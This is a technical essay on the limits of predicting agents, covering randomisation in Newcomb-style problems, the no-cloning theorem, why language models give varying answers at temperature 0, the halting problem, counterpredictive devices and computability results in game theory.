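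People who think it is unfair to punish randomising compare it to punishing an agent for using a particular decision theory. Any theory can be made to lose that way, so the loss is not evidence about whether the theory is good. *How to formalize predictors* proposes that the predictor should instead sample the player's decision, which leads to Aaronson's formula. The post argues that requiring the predictor to foresee every source of randomness demands too much of it, and objects to rules that leave the player without a best strategy. For instance, if Omega fills the box unless the player is *certain* to take both, the player does better by moving the probability of taking both closer to 1 without reaching it, so no probability is best.

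Oesterheld and Conitzer defend punishing agents who randomize, arguing that the decision to consult a coin should be as predictable as any other decision, even if nobody can predict how the coin will land. In their main example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so buying a box loses 25 cents on average. A causal decision theorist buys one anyway, because at least one box must seem at least 50% likely to contain $3, which makes it look worth $1.50 or more.

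A buyer who picks a box by tossing an unpredictable fair coin gains 50 cents on average, because the seller can predict the choice correctly only half the time. To prevent this, the seller can empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to consider this less realistic than predicting a deterministic choice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer have the stronger argument about fairness, because a player's probability of taking one box is a fact about how the player behaves, unlike a private fact such as which theory the player believes. But punishing a player for randomising only gives the player a reason to be predictable, and doesn't show that the predictor can predict the result.

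The coin must also be independent of the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics* (2024) considers a similar offer in which the predictor simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take. If the buyer and the simulation randomise independently, the best policy is to pick a box at random. If they can't, for example because both use the same seed, the buyer always picks the empty box and does better to buy nothing. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) says that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice, but that a theory of choice should not depend on this.

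### Brains and the no-cloning theorem

A human player has no program text that anyone can copy. By Aaronson's formula, quantum chance in the brain would not protect such a player from the predictor, because a predictor who knew the probabilities could fill the box accordingly. Prediction depends on whether anyone could learn enough about a brain to calculate those probabilities, which is a separate question from whether agency requires undetermined choice.

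Aaronson imagines a chooser who counts the letters in some words from a childhood memory and takes one box because the total is odd. Since the choice could depend on any memory, he concludes that a reliable predictor would have to run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the person. A reader called Wolfgang objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which may depend on a small part of the brain. Wolfgang added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether the person knew and accepted it. This seems right for most people, who don't choose by counting letters, but not for someone who is trying to be hard to predict.

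Quantum mechanics may prevent a predictor from making a perfect copy. The *no-cloning theorem* says that no physical process can take a system in an arbitrary, unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. A *qubit*, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩.

Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the rest of the information about α and β. Suppose a machine copies 0 and 1 correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn the combination into

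α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

But two independent copies of the original would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero, so a machine that can copy 0 and 1 cannot copy a combination of them.

The same calculation shows why the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from copying an ordinary program, which consists entirely of 0s and 1s. In the circuit described earlier, about 1,300 electrons separate a 0 from a 1, so someone can read the bit without disturbing it. Anyone with access to the machine can copy the code, the stored state and the seed, and run the copy before the original. Aaronson remarks that even a program that could pass for human in conversation would look crude to someone who could read, trace and copy its code.

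A program that runs on a quantum computer might not be feasible to copy. Research on *quantum copy-protection* shows that, at least in a few special cases, one can build a quantum state that computes a function but that nobody can feasibly use to make another state that computes it.

The theorem protects a brain from prediction only if unknown quantum states affect its decisions. The opening and closing of the channels that make a neuron fire looks random, and neuroscientists do not know how much of this apparent randomness comes from quantum events. Even if much of it does, the predictor may be able to get the probabilities from something larger and easier to measure. In Aaronson's example, one can examine a drifting laser instead of measuring each particle of its light. He therefore looks for quantum states that have come down from the early universe without passing through anything a predictor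 could measure. One candidate is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, but a person deep in a mine would be shielded from it, and it seems odd that they would become more predictable there. Aaronson considers the question open and is sceptical of his own proposal.

Predicting people fairly well doesn't require a perfect copy of them. Aaronson wrote a program that asked users to press G or H in any order and guessed the next key from simple patterns in their earlier presses. It was right about 70% of the time.

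### Why language models give different answers to the same prompt

A language model writes by calculating a score for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, then adding one token to the text and repeating. Usually it picks the token partly at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Even with the *temperature* set to 0, the same prompt often gives different answers, although the model then always picks the highest-scoring token and so should give the same answer every time.

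The differences start with rounding. Computers store most non-whole numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

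Thinking Machines Lab found that differences in results are not usually caused by the timing of a graphics chip's cores, although this is a common explanation. The lab repeated one large multiplication a thousand times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. The chip's many cores work at once, and the order of addition can depend on which core finishes first. When it does, timing matters even to a program that never reads a clock.

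When the same prompt gets different answers, the usual cause is other people's requests. A server processes many prompts together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. If the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum alone. If it is small, the server may split each sum among several cores so that none are idle, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The server is deterministic, since the same set of requests gives the same answers, but each user sees only their own. A predictor who has the model and the prompt still lacks the other requests, which are in effect part of the input.

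Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Rounding matters only when two tokens have nearly the same score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested a small model on 32,640 token choices, first running each text alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19%, and in every case the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing. A small rate per token can still affect many answers, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. If each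 token had a 0.19% chance of changing, independently of the others, about 85% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change. In the paper's test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

A predictor also needs to know what hardware the program runs on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can change a model's answers. The effect is especially large in models that reason at length before answering, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

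Several fixes have appeared since 2025:

- **Fixed order of addition.** Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected operations so that the order no longer depends on the batch, and all thousand answers about Feynman came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method.
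- **Checking.** *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast calculation and checks its tokens against a slower one that always gives the same result. Another system, MarginGate, checks only close calls. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, it made one model's answers reproducible by checking about 19% of the tokens.
- **More digits.** Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens when they stored numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, but this roughly doubles the memory and computation needed.
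- **Training.** They also trained a model to leave wider gaps between its top two scores. This reduced the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1%, at a cost of 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy.

The first three can make a model reproducible at temperature 0, while training only makes differences rarer. If the model picks tokens at random, a predictor also needs the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats random sampling and rounding as separate problems, since a seed determines the random choices but not the rounding. Rounding also affects a predictor who wants only the probabilities, because, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes, they can vary slightly between runs.

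Two copies of an agent built on a language model can receive the same prompt and choose differently just because one server is busier, even though neither machine has malfunctioned. Carlsmith claims that copies choose alike unless something malfunctions. This holds for these agents if the input includes the whole batch of prompts processed together, or if both servers use the same kind of chip, the same seed and a fixed order of addition.

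## Programs that cannot be predicted

A predictor can fail even if it has everything that an agent's output depends on and the machine never makes an error. The calculation may take too long or never finish, or the prediction may reach the agent and change what it does.

### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Imagine a predictor, itself a program, that always answers this question correctly. Anyone could then build it into the following program, *q*:

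```
1  read the text of a program p
2  ask the predictor whether p stops when its input is its own text
3  if the predictor answers "yes", loop forever
4  otherwise, stop
```

When *q* is given its own text as input, line 2 uses the predictor to check whether *q* stops on that input. If the predictor returns yes, *q* loops forever, and if it returns no, *q* stops. The predictor is wrong either way, so no program can solve the halting problem for every program and input.

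The same trick works for moves in a game. Suppose line 2 predicts whether *p* cooperates or defects, and the last two lines make the opposite move. Any predictor that always gives an answer will be wrong about this player.

Textbooks usually credit the proof to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the paper contains neither the problem nor this argument, and that its machines never stop. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because he proved the same thing about an equivalent problem, whether a program will ever print a given symbol.

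The proof shows that no program can compute the function *T*, which is true of programs that stop and false of all others, but *T* itself exists. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey overstated the result in 1965, when he published a version of the proof and concluded that *T* "cannot exist". As egdaylight recounts in a blog post, a reader named H. G. ApSimon objected that *T* obviously exists, since every program either stops or does not.

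For each predictor, the proof constructs a program *q* that the predictor gets wrong. It does not construct a single program that every predictor gets wrong. A second predictor can get *q* right by running the first predictor on *q* and reversing its answer, but the second predictor will be wrong about some other program.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond stopping. According to *Rice's theorem*, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it is still easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "defect", but no program can always tell whether another will ever print it. For any program *f* that prints nothing, we can write a player that first runs *f* and then prints "defect". The player prints "defect" exactly if *f* stops,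 so a predictor that could always foresee the printing could also solve the halting problem.

### Predicting by running and by analysis

Both theorems are about programs that may run for any length of time, but a player in a game usually has a deadline. If a player must move within a million steps or forfeit, a predictor can find out what it does by running it for a million steps. This works even on a player designed to do the opposite of the prediction. To get the prediction, that player has to run the predictor, which has to run the player for up to a million steps, so the player runs out of time before it gets an answer and forfeits. The outside predictor has more time, so it can run the player to the deadline and predict the forfeit.

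Running a program can show that it stops, but a predictor has to analyse the program to show that it never will. For example, if a machine returns to exactly the same internal state and memory contents as before, it will repeat the same steps forever, so the predictor doesn't need to run it any longer.

The largest exercise of this kind concerns small Turing machines. *S*(*n*) is the greatest number of steps that a machine with *n* internal states and two symbols can take before it stops, starting from a tape of zeros. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that *S*(5) is 47,176,870, the first new value of *S* in over 40 years. The proof lists 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one ever stops. It is written in Coq, a system in which a computer checks every step of the proof.

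Anyone can predict whether a five-state machine will stop on such a tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps. If it is still going after that, it will never stop. No program can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, because such a program could be used in the same way to solve the halting problem.

*Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025), from an earlier stage of the project, describes a way to analyse programs without a universal method. It uses programs that each recognise one kind of endless behaviour and answer "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown". A predictor that may answer "unknown" never has to be wrong about *q*.

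Some programs are hard to predict although nobody designed them to be. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a program that searches for twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit for each pair it finds. Whether it prints forever depends on whether there are infinitely many such pairs. But a programmer who wants other agents to be able to predict a player can write code that is easy to analyse. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the predictor only has to analyse that one program.

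### Programs without a shortcut

Analysis can also save a predictor a great deal of work. The simple random-number generator described earlier returns to its seed, 7, after sixteen steps and then repeats. A billion is a multiple of 16, so the billionth number is 7, and the predictor doesn't have to calculate the numbers before it. Similarly, computing 3^16 by repeatedly multiplying by 3 takes fifteen multiplications, but squaring repeatedly, starting from 3, takes only four.

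The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most processes allow no such shortcut. He called a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its state after *n* steps is to go through all the steps before it. His main examples were cellular automata, such as rows of black and white cells in which each cell changes at every step according to its neighbours' colours.

*Explaining Emergence* (2023) objects that this definition is too fragile, because a process would no longer count as irreducible if slightly different steps could reach the same state. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) avoids this problem by requiring that every program for the *n*th result pass through approximately the same series of earlier results. Using a definition of this kind, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) proves that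 the *n*th state of an irreducible process cannot be calculated faster than by simulating the process.

"Faster" here means faster by more than a constant factor, so a predictor whose computer is ten times as fast as the agent's can still finish in a tenth of the time. Irreducible programs can therefore be predicted, but the predictor has to do about as much computation as the agent, and can finish first only if it has better hardware or starts sooner.

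It is hard to show that any particular process is irreducible. Zwirn suggests a process that adds the first bit of 3, the second bit of 9, the third bit of 27 and so on up to the *n*th bit of 3^*n*, then reports the first bit of the total. He says only that this "could well be" irreducible. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) raises the general question of whether no shortcut exists or nobody has found one. A process with a shortcut can also look irreducible. Researchers whom Zwirn cites took a game with an easy shortcut and rewrote it in an equivalent form that seemed to have none.

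A predictor may not need the details. Zwirn also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some automata are predictable in broad outline although their fine detail seems irreducible. Others, such as rule 30, seem unpredictable even in outline. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the predictor needs only one bit, whether the other player will cooperate or defect. If a program runs through a billion irreducible steps and then defects whatever the result, anyone who reads its last line can predict its move.

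### Whether a simulation is the agent

If there is no shortcut, the predictor has to run the agent's own calculation. It is debatable whether this predicts the agent's choice or is already the agent choosing.

Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a web page from a research programme in physics, argues for the second view with a version of Newcomb's problem about puppies. An automaton programmed to get as many puppies as possible can open box A or open both A and B. Box B always holds one puppy. The predictor puts three puppies in A if it predicts that the automaton will open only A, and one if it predicts that it will open both. The automaton therefore gets three puppies by opening only A and two by opening both.

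The predictor runs a perfect simulation of the automaton and uses the simulation's choice to decide whether to fill box A. A perfect simulation has the same information as the automaton and reasons in the same way, so neither can know which of the two it is. The simulation must allow that the boxes may still be empty and that its own choice will determine what goes in them. It therefore opens only A, and so does the automaton.

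This argument appeals to people who otherwise favour taking both boxes, because it does not require the choice to affect the past. Let *s* be the chance that the chooser is the simulation. If it is, opening only A causes the predictor to put in two extra puppies. If it is not, opening only A costs one puppy. Opening only A is better on average if

2*s* > 1 − *s*,

which is true whenever *s* is more than one third. Causal decision theory agrees, since this counts only what the choice causes.

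The argument works only if the simulation values puppies that the original automaton gets. We can easily stipulate this for an automaton, but a selfish person might care only about money they will be able to spend themselves. A simulation of such a person would gain nothing by filling the original's box.

Constructor Theory extends the argument to people, assuming that a free choice creates new knowledge. Nobody can have that knowledge before someone creates it, so the only way to predict the choice is to simulate the person, which creates the knowledge first. The prediction comes before the original person's choice but after the simulated person's. A choice that depends on a quantum measurement is different, because no simulation could predict it with certainty.

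The argument is weakest where it claims that simulation is the only way to predict a choice. Nobody has proved that human choices are irreducible, and people often predict their friends without reproducing their thoughts. Algebra showed that the player in the five-line program never cooperates when its two inputs are equal. Someone can use that result to predict the player without running the program, and no step of the algebra involves making a choice.

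Even a predictor who simulates an agent may need to simulate only a small part of it. You might know that a friend would take one box without knowing what they would draw if you handed them a pencil. At most, you have reproduced their reasoning about boxes. Theorists who identify an agent with its decision algorithm count this reproduced reasoning as an earlier run of the same agent, while those who identify an agent with a particular body or machine do not. The two sides can still agree about what the predictor will say and when.

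### Devices that defy an announced prediction

So far, the agent has not learned what the predictor expects. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that does the opposite of whatever anyone tells it that it will do. Its program needs only two lines:

```
1  read the prediction
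2  if it is "green", flash red; otherwise, flash green
```

This is a *counterpredictive device*. It is deterministic, cheap to build and easy to understand, but every prediction that someone gives it is wrong.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, express the problem with equations. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the device's action. A successful prediction requires *P* = *A*, but the device makes *A* = not-*P*. Together these give

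*P* = not-*P*,

which has no solution. A device that always complied would make *A* = *P*, and then every prediction would be correct.

The predictor has enough information to predict the light, and its prediction fails only when the device receives it. Suppose the predictor prints "green" whenever it cannot find a correct answer. An observer who knows this can predict that the light will be red, and so can the predictor. But the predictor cannot correctly print "red", because the light would then be green.

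In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future, partly because it cannot hold complete and current information about itself. From 1960 Donald MacKay asked whether people could believe a prediction of their own choice, since believing it might change the brain it described. He concluded that no prediction of a choice is true until the person has made that choice. Rummens and Cuypers reject this, because a prediction can be true even if telling the person about it would have made it false.

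The economist Bryan Caplan has used the idea to argue for free will. He says that if physics fixes what he will do, someone should be able to tell him whether he is about to raise his arm, but he could then do the opposite. *Fixed points and free will*, a post that discusses his argument, points out that a program that reads one bit and prints the other can also do the opposite of what it is told it will do.

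The device is still puzzling if the universe is deterministic. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces at work, and could calculate the whole future. If this intelligence were part of the universe and had to tell the box its prediction, it seems the prediction should be both right and wrong.

Ismael's solution is that no part of the universe could be such a being, because determinism fixes the future only given the *total* state of the world. However long a list of past events is, Newton's laws allow a universe in which all those events happened and the next event was different, because something not on the list could have exerted an extra force. The list determines the future only if we add that it is complete, and nobody can establish that by collecting more items.

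Relativity leads to the same conclusion. What happens here in an hour can depend on anything that could reach us by then. A particle half a light-hour away, travelling towards us at nearly the speed of light, will arrive in about half an hour and might flip a bit in the device, but no signal can reach us early enough to give useful warning. Ismael considers this more than ignorance, because in relativity there is no objective sense in which such distant events have already happened.

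This explains why a perfect predictor of everything is impossible, but it is not the main reason predictions of the box fail. In practice, the box's light depends on two lines of code and one input, and a stray particle hardly ever matters. Ismael's second point is more useful here. The missing input is the prediction itself, so the predictor must first predict what it will predict. Each time it does, it has to revise the prediction, which changes the input again. Knowing more about the past does not help, because the past affects the light only through the prediction.

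Ismael uses the same point against the physicist Seth Lloyd, who argued that people cannot generally know their decisions in advance because of the halting problem, and because simulating a decision takes at least as much work as making it. Ismael replies that even a person who could do the calculation instantly could use the result to decide otherwise. This is true of anyone who wants to defy the prediction, but most people do not always want to. In an example from Rummens and Cuypers, someone predicts that you will help your neighbour repair a shed tomorrow. If you see no good reason not to help, you may still help after hearing the prediction.

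Announcing a prediction often has no effect on the outcome. Rummens and Cuypers note that calculating Jupiter's orbit has no noticeable effect on Jupiter. But predictions about elections and share prices can affect the outcome, because voters and investors act on them.

### A device that works out the prediction itself

A predictor can avoid the two-line device's trick by keeping the prediction secret. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that secrecy is not always enough. He imagined someone whose strongest wish is to prove a predictor wrong, and who has the same information as the predictor and enough time to work out what follows from it. We can call this person the avoider. The argument is short:

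1. Suppose the shared information implies that the avoider will turn left.
2. The avoider can work this out too, and will therefore turn right.
3. So the information did not lead to a correct prediction.

The same reasoning applies to any other prediction, so Scriven concluded that such a choice is unpredictable in principle, even in a deterministic world and even if nobody announces anything. He noted that a computer could be the avoider, and that an avoider with *n* options can prove at most *n* − 1 predictors wrong. If one predictor predicts left and another predicts right, one of them will be correct.

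David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that this argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the avoider both have enough time to finish their calculations. But the longer the avoider calculates, the more the predictor has to calculate to foresee the result, and vice versa. Suppose each works by simulating the other. If the predictor needs *x* steps and the avoider *y*, then *x* must be greater than *y* and *y* greater than *x*, which is impossible.

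The predictor and the avoider therefore cannot both finish. If the predictor can do ten million steps and the avoider one million, the avoider has to choose before it can compute the prediction, and the predictor can compute that choice. If the avoider can do more steps than the predictor, the predictor can only guess. Any given avoider can be predicted by some sufficiently powerful predictor, but every predictor fails on some avoider, and the halting problem has the same structure. Scriven's argument needs a single avoider that no predictor can predict, but it does not provide one.

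Lewis and Richardson argue that if the avoider has unlimited time to postpone its choice until it knows the prediction, the predictor could have unlimited time too. Each would then wait for the other, and neither would finish.

Rummens and Cuypers think that the predictor's speed does not matter if it has to give its answer at a set time and the device learns the answer with time left to react. This is right about the box with two lights, but it does not solve the problem with Scriven's version, where the avoider has to calculate the prediction itself. They also accuse Scriven of confusing what the information implies with what the predictor can work out. The information may well imply that the avoider turns right, and an outside observer could deduce this, even if the predictor cannot do so without giving the avoider a prediction to contradict.

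A predictor of programs must keep its prediction secret from a device that would read it, and must be able to do more computation than a device that would calculate it.

### Forecasts that give a probability

A predictor that has to announce something might do better to announce a probability. Suppose that a device, when told that it will flash green with probability *p*, does so with probability *f*(*p*). The announcement is correct if

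*f*(*p*) = *p*,

and a value of *p* that satisfies this is a *fixed point* of *f*.

If *f* is continuous, meaning its value never jumps as *p* changes, it always has a fixed point. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The difference never jumps either, so it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1. For devices with more than two actions, *Fixed points and free will* gets the same result from a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Reflective oracles use a similar idea to let two predictors forecast each other.

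Suppose the device uses *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p* to contradict the forecast. When it receives a forecast of 90%, it flashes green 10% of the time. But *p* = 1 − *p* when *p* is one half, so a forecast of 50% is correct. Scriven suggested this rule for defeating statistical predictions, and it defeats every forecast except 50%. For a milder device with *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, the correct forecast is 60%.

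The economist Herbert Simon applied this reasoning to elections. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses half a percentage point for every point a published forecast puts her above 50%. A forecast of 54% would be wrong, because she would then get 52%. The correct public forecast is about 52.7%, because publishing it would reduce her vote to that same figure.

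Scriven replied that voters' reactions may jump at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote, but 10% of the electorate desert her if a forecast says she will win. She then gets 44% if the forecast gives her more than 50%, and 54% otherwise, so no forecast of her vote is correct. If only 3% desert her, she still wins with 51%, and a forecast of 51% is correct.

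A device can also jump from one action to another as the forecast changes. *Fixed points and free will* gives a rule for a device with two actions, 0 and 1, that ensures no forecast can match what the device does. If the forecast gives either action a probability of at least 75%, the device takes the other one, and otherwise it takes 0.

According to the post, a physical device probably could not follow such a rule exactly, because a real transistor responds continuously to voltage. If the device read the forecast as a voltage, some value near its threshold would produce a response that matched the forecast, although the predictor might need extreme precision to hit that value.

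A commenter objected that the theorem does not apply to an ordinary digital machine, because such a machine reads a forecast as a string of digits. With two decimal places, there are only 101 possible forecasts, and a programmer can choose the response to each one separately. A program that flashes green for 0.50 or less and red for anything higher makes all 101 wrong. The author agreed about digital machines but argued that the theorem would apply to a quantum computer that received the forecast as a quantum state.

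Even a correct probability can be of little use. If a device flashes green half the time after receiving a forecast of 50%, the forecast is accurate but no better than a coin toss for guessing the next flash. Another commenter applied this to Newcomb's problem. If the fixed point is a 70% chance of taking one box, and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, the contents match the choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

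## What happens when two agents try to predict each other

Scriven's avoider sets out to defeat a prediction. In acausal trade, both parties want the predictions to succeed, and each would happily show the other its program. Even so, they can fail to predict each other. Suppose that two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, P and Q, both run this program:

```
1  read the other player's program
2  run that program, giving it this program to read
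3  if it prints "cooperate", print "cooperate"
4  otherwise, print "defect"
```

When P reaches line 2, it starts a simulated Q. The simulated Q reaches line 2 and starts a simulated P, which reaches line 2 and starts another simulated Q. Every copy waits for the copy inside it, so none reaches line 3. The real Q gets stuck in the same way. On an actual computer, each copy takes up memory, so the machine eventually runs out and the program crashes without making a move.

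*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same regress from *The Princess Bride*. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley would expect Vizzini to think.

Unlike the program in the halting problem, P and Q do not make every prediction false. If both cooperate, each has followed line 3, and if both defect, each has followed line 4. Anyone who reads the program can see both solutions, but P and Q can't find either one by simulating each other.

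A bigger computer would not help. Suppose that P contains a complete running model of Q, so that P's memory can represent every state Q might be in. P also needs at least one bit for itself, for instance to record whether it has finished. P therefore has at least twice as many possible states as Q:

*N*(P) ≥ 2*N*(Q)

If Q also contains a complete running model of P, then *N*(Q) ≥ 2*N*(P), and so *N*(P) ≥ 4*N*(P), which is impossible for a finite machine. Lewis and Richardson's argument about the predictor and the avoider works the same way, but counts steps instead of memory. Two programs can still hold each other's *text*, because a stored text does not have to run. But at least one of them must predict the other using a method that needs fewer resources than full simulation, such as analyzing the text or running a simulation with a random chance of stopping early.

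### Players as computing machines

Economists ran into this regress in the 1980s, when some tried to define a perfectly rational player precisely. Binmore (1988), in *Modeling Rational Players*, explored how to model such players as computing machines. Each machine receives a full description of its opponent before it moves. A rational player would then be a machine that always finds a *best reply*, the move that earns the most against whatever the opponent actually does.

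In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) explains why the players have to be programs and not any rules for responding to opponents. Suppose there were three types of player, and every table listing one of two moves against each type counted as a type. There would be 2³ = 8 such tables, and so eight types. But eight types allow 2⁸ = 256 tables, and so on without end. Programs avoid this because each is a finite text, and most of the possible tables have no program.

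Matching Pennies is the simplest game in which no machine always finds a best reply. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short proof. If two machines that always found a best reply played each other, each move would be a best reply to the other, so the moves would form a Nash equilibrium. But for any pair of definite moves, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no such pair is an equilibrium.

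In 1990 the economist Luca Anderlini proved the general result that no Turing machine gives the right reply to every opponent. His machines receive all the relevant information and have no time limit. Rubinstein shows how this can happen even in a game that looks easy:

| | Second player plays *a* | Second player plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **First player plays *a*** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **First player plays *b*** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
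| **First player plays *c*** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Because a program may run forever, the game needs a default, and here a player whose program never answers plays *b*. The first player's best reply is *a* against *a*, and *c* against *b*. Take any program M for the first player, and give the second player this one:

```
1  run M, giving it this program to read
2  if M plays a, play b
3  otherwise, play a
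```

M is wrong in every case. If M plays *a*, its opponent plays *b*, and M should have played *c*. If M plays *b* or *c*, its opponent plays *a*, and M should have played *a*. If M never answers, its opponent never gets past line 1, so both play *b* by default, and M should have played *c*.

The second player gives up points by using this trick, because playing *a* earns it more than *b* whatever the first player does. A first player who expected a sensible opponent would therefore play *a* and collect 3 points, which makes the example less worrying than it first looks. But Anderlini also proved a version in which every machine tries to maximise its own payoff. He traced the difficulty to the fact that no machine can always tell whether another player is rational.

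Whether a rational player exists can depend on the default. In the game Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice, but one prefers *a* and the other prefers *b*. If the default is *b* for both, a program that runs its opponent and copies the result chooses correctly against every opponent. If the opponent never answers, neither does the copier, so both get *b* by default. If the two players have different defaults, no program chooses correctly against every opponent. Descriptions of games usually don't mention a default because they assume that players reach a decision.

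Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict which programs may play. Nachbar reports that David Canning did this for many games, choosing each restricted set so that if one player uses a program from the set, the other does best by using one too. But every such set contains a rule for selecting an equilibrium. In the Battle of the Sexes, one set's rule might select *a* and another's *b*, so a player from the first set would do badly against a player from the second.

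These problems don't arise in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection is the best reply to anything the opponent does, so a one-line program that ignores its opponent and defects always plays the best reply. Rubinstein doubts that the impossibility results reveal much about how real players reason, and thinks ordinary limits on time, memory and observation matter more.

### Best replies that no program can carry out

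The problem also arises in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) considers games that two players repeat forever, with later points counting for less. In a large class of these games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some programs play strategies to which no program can play a best reply.

Such an opponent can give the player a series of tests. In test *n*, the player answers "yes" by cooperating or "no" by defecting. The opponent numbers all programs and runs program *n* on input *n*, a few more steps every round. If program *n* ever prints the answer the player gave in test *n*, the opponent defects forever. Suppose the opponent also chooses its other moves so that "yes" and "no" are otherwise worth the same to the player.

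In each test *n*, the player does best by giving a different answer from program *n*. But if a program chooses the player's answers, that program is somewhere on the list, say at number *k*. In test *k*, the player gives the same answer as program *k*, and the opponent eventually discovers the match. So every player that is a program is eventually punished, while a player whose answers no program could produce can avoid punishment forever.

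Although the theorem rules out a perfect reply by a program, a nearly perfect one is always available. Suppose each round counts for 90% as much as the one before. All the rounds after the hundredth then have about 0.003% of the total weight. A program can store the best reply's first 100 moves in a table and play anything after that. Since each round is worth between 0 and 5 points, this lowers its weighted average score by at most about 0.00013 points.

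### Nachbar's conflict between predicting and choosing well

Nachbar's main result concerns players who don't know each other's strategies and have to learn from experience. Each player starts with a belief that assigns probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and always chooses a best reply to it.

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other if each player assigns some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. Under this condition, called the *grain of truth*, play also comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. Nachbar showed that even open-minded players can fail to meet the condition.

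In his example, Ann and Ben play repeated rounds of Matching Pennies. Ann wins a round if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each thinks the other may show heads every time, show tails every time or toss a fair coin every time. Ann's best plan is to show either side in the first round and then keep showing whatever Ben showed in that round. Ben's best plan is the same, except that he keeps showing the opposite of what Ann showed in the first round.

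Suppose both show heads in the first round. From the second round on, Ann always shows heads, Ben always shows tails, and Ann loses every round. She has now seen Ben show both heads and tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so she is certain that he is tossing a coin. A thousand tails in a row will not change her mind, because the strategies she considers do not include "heads once, then tails forever".

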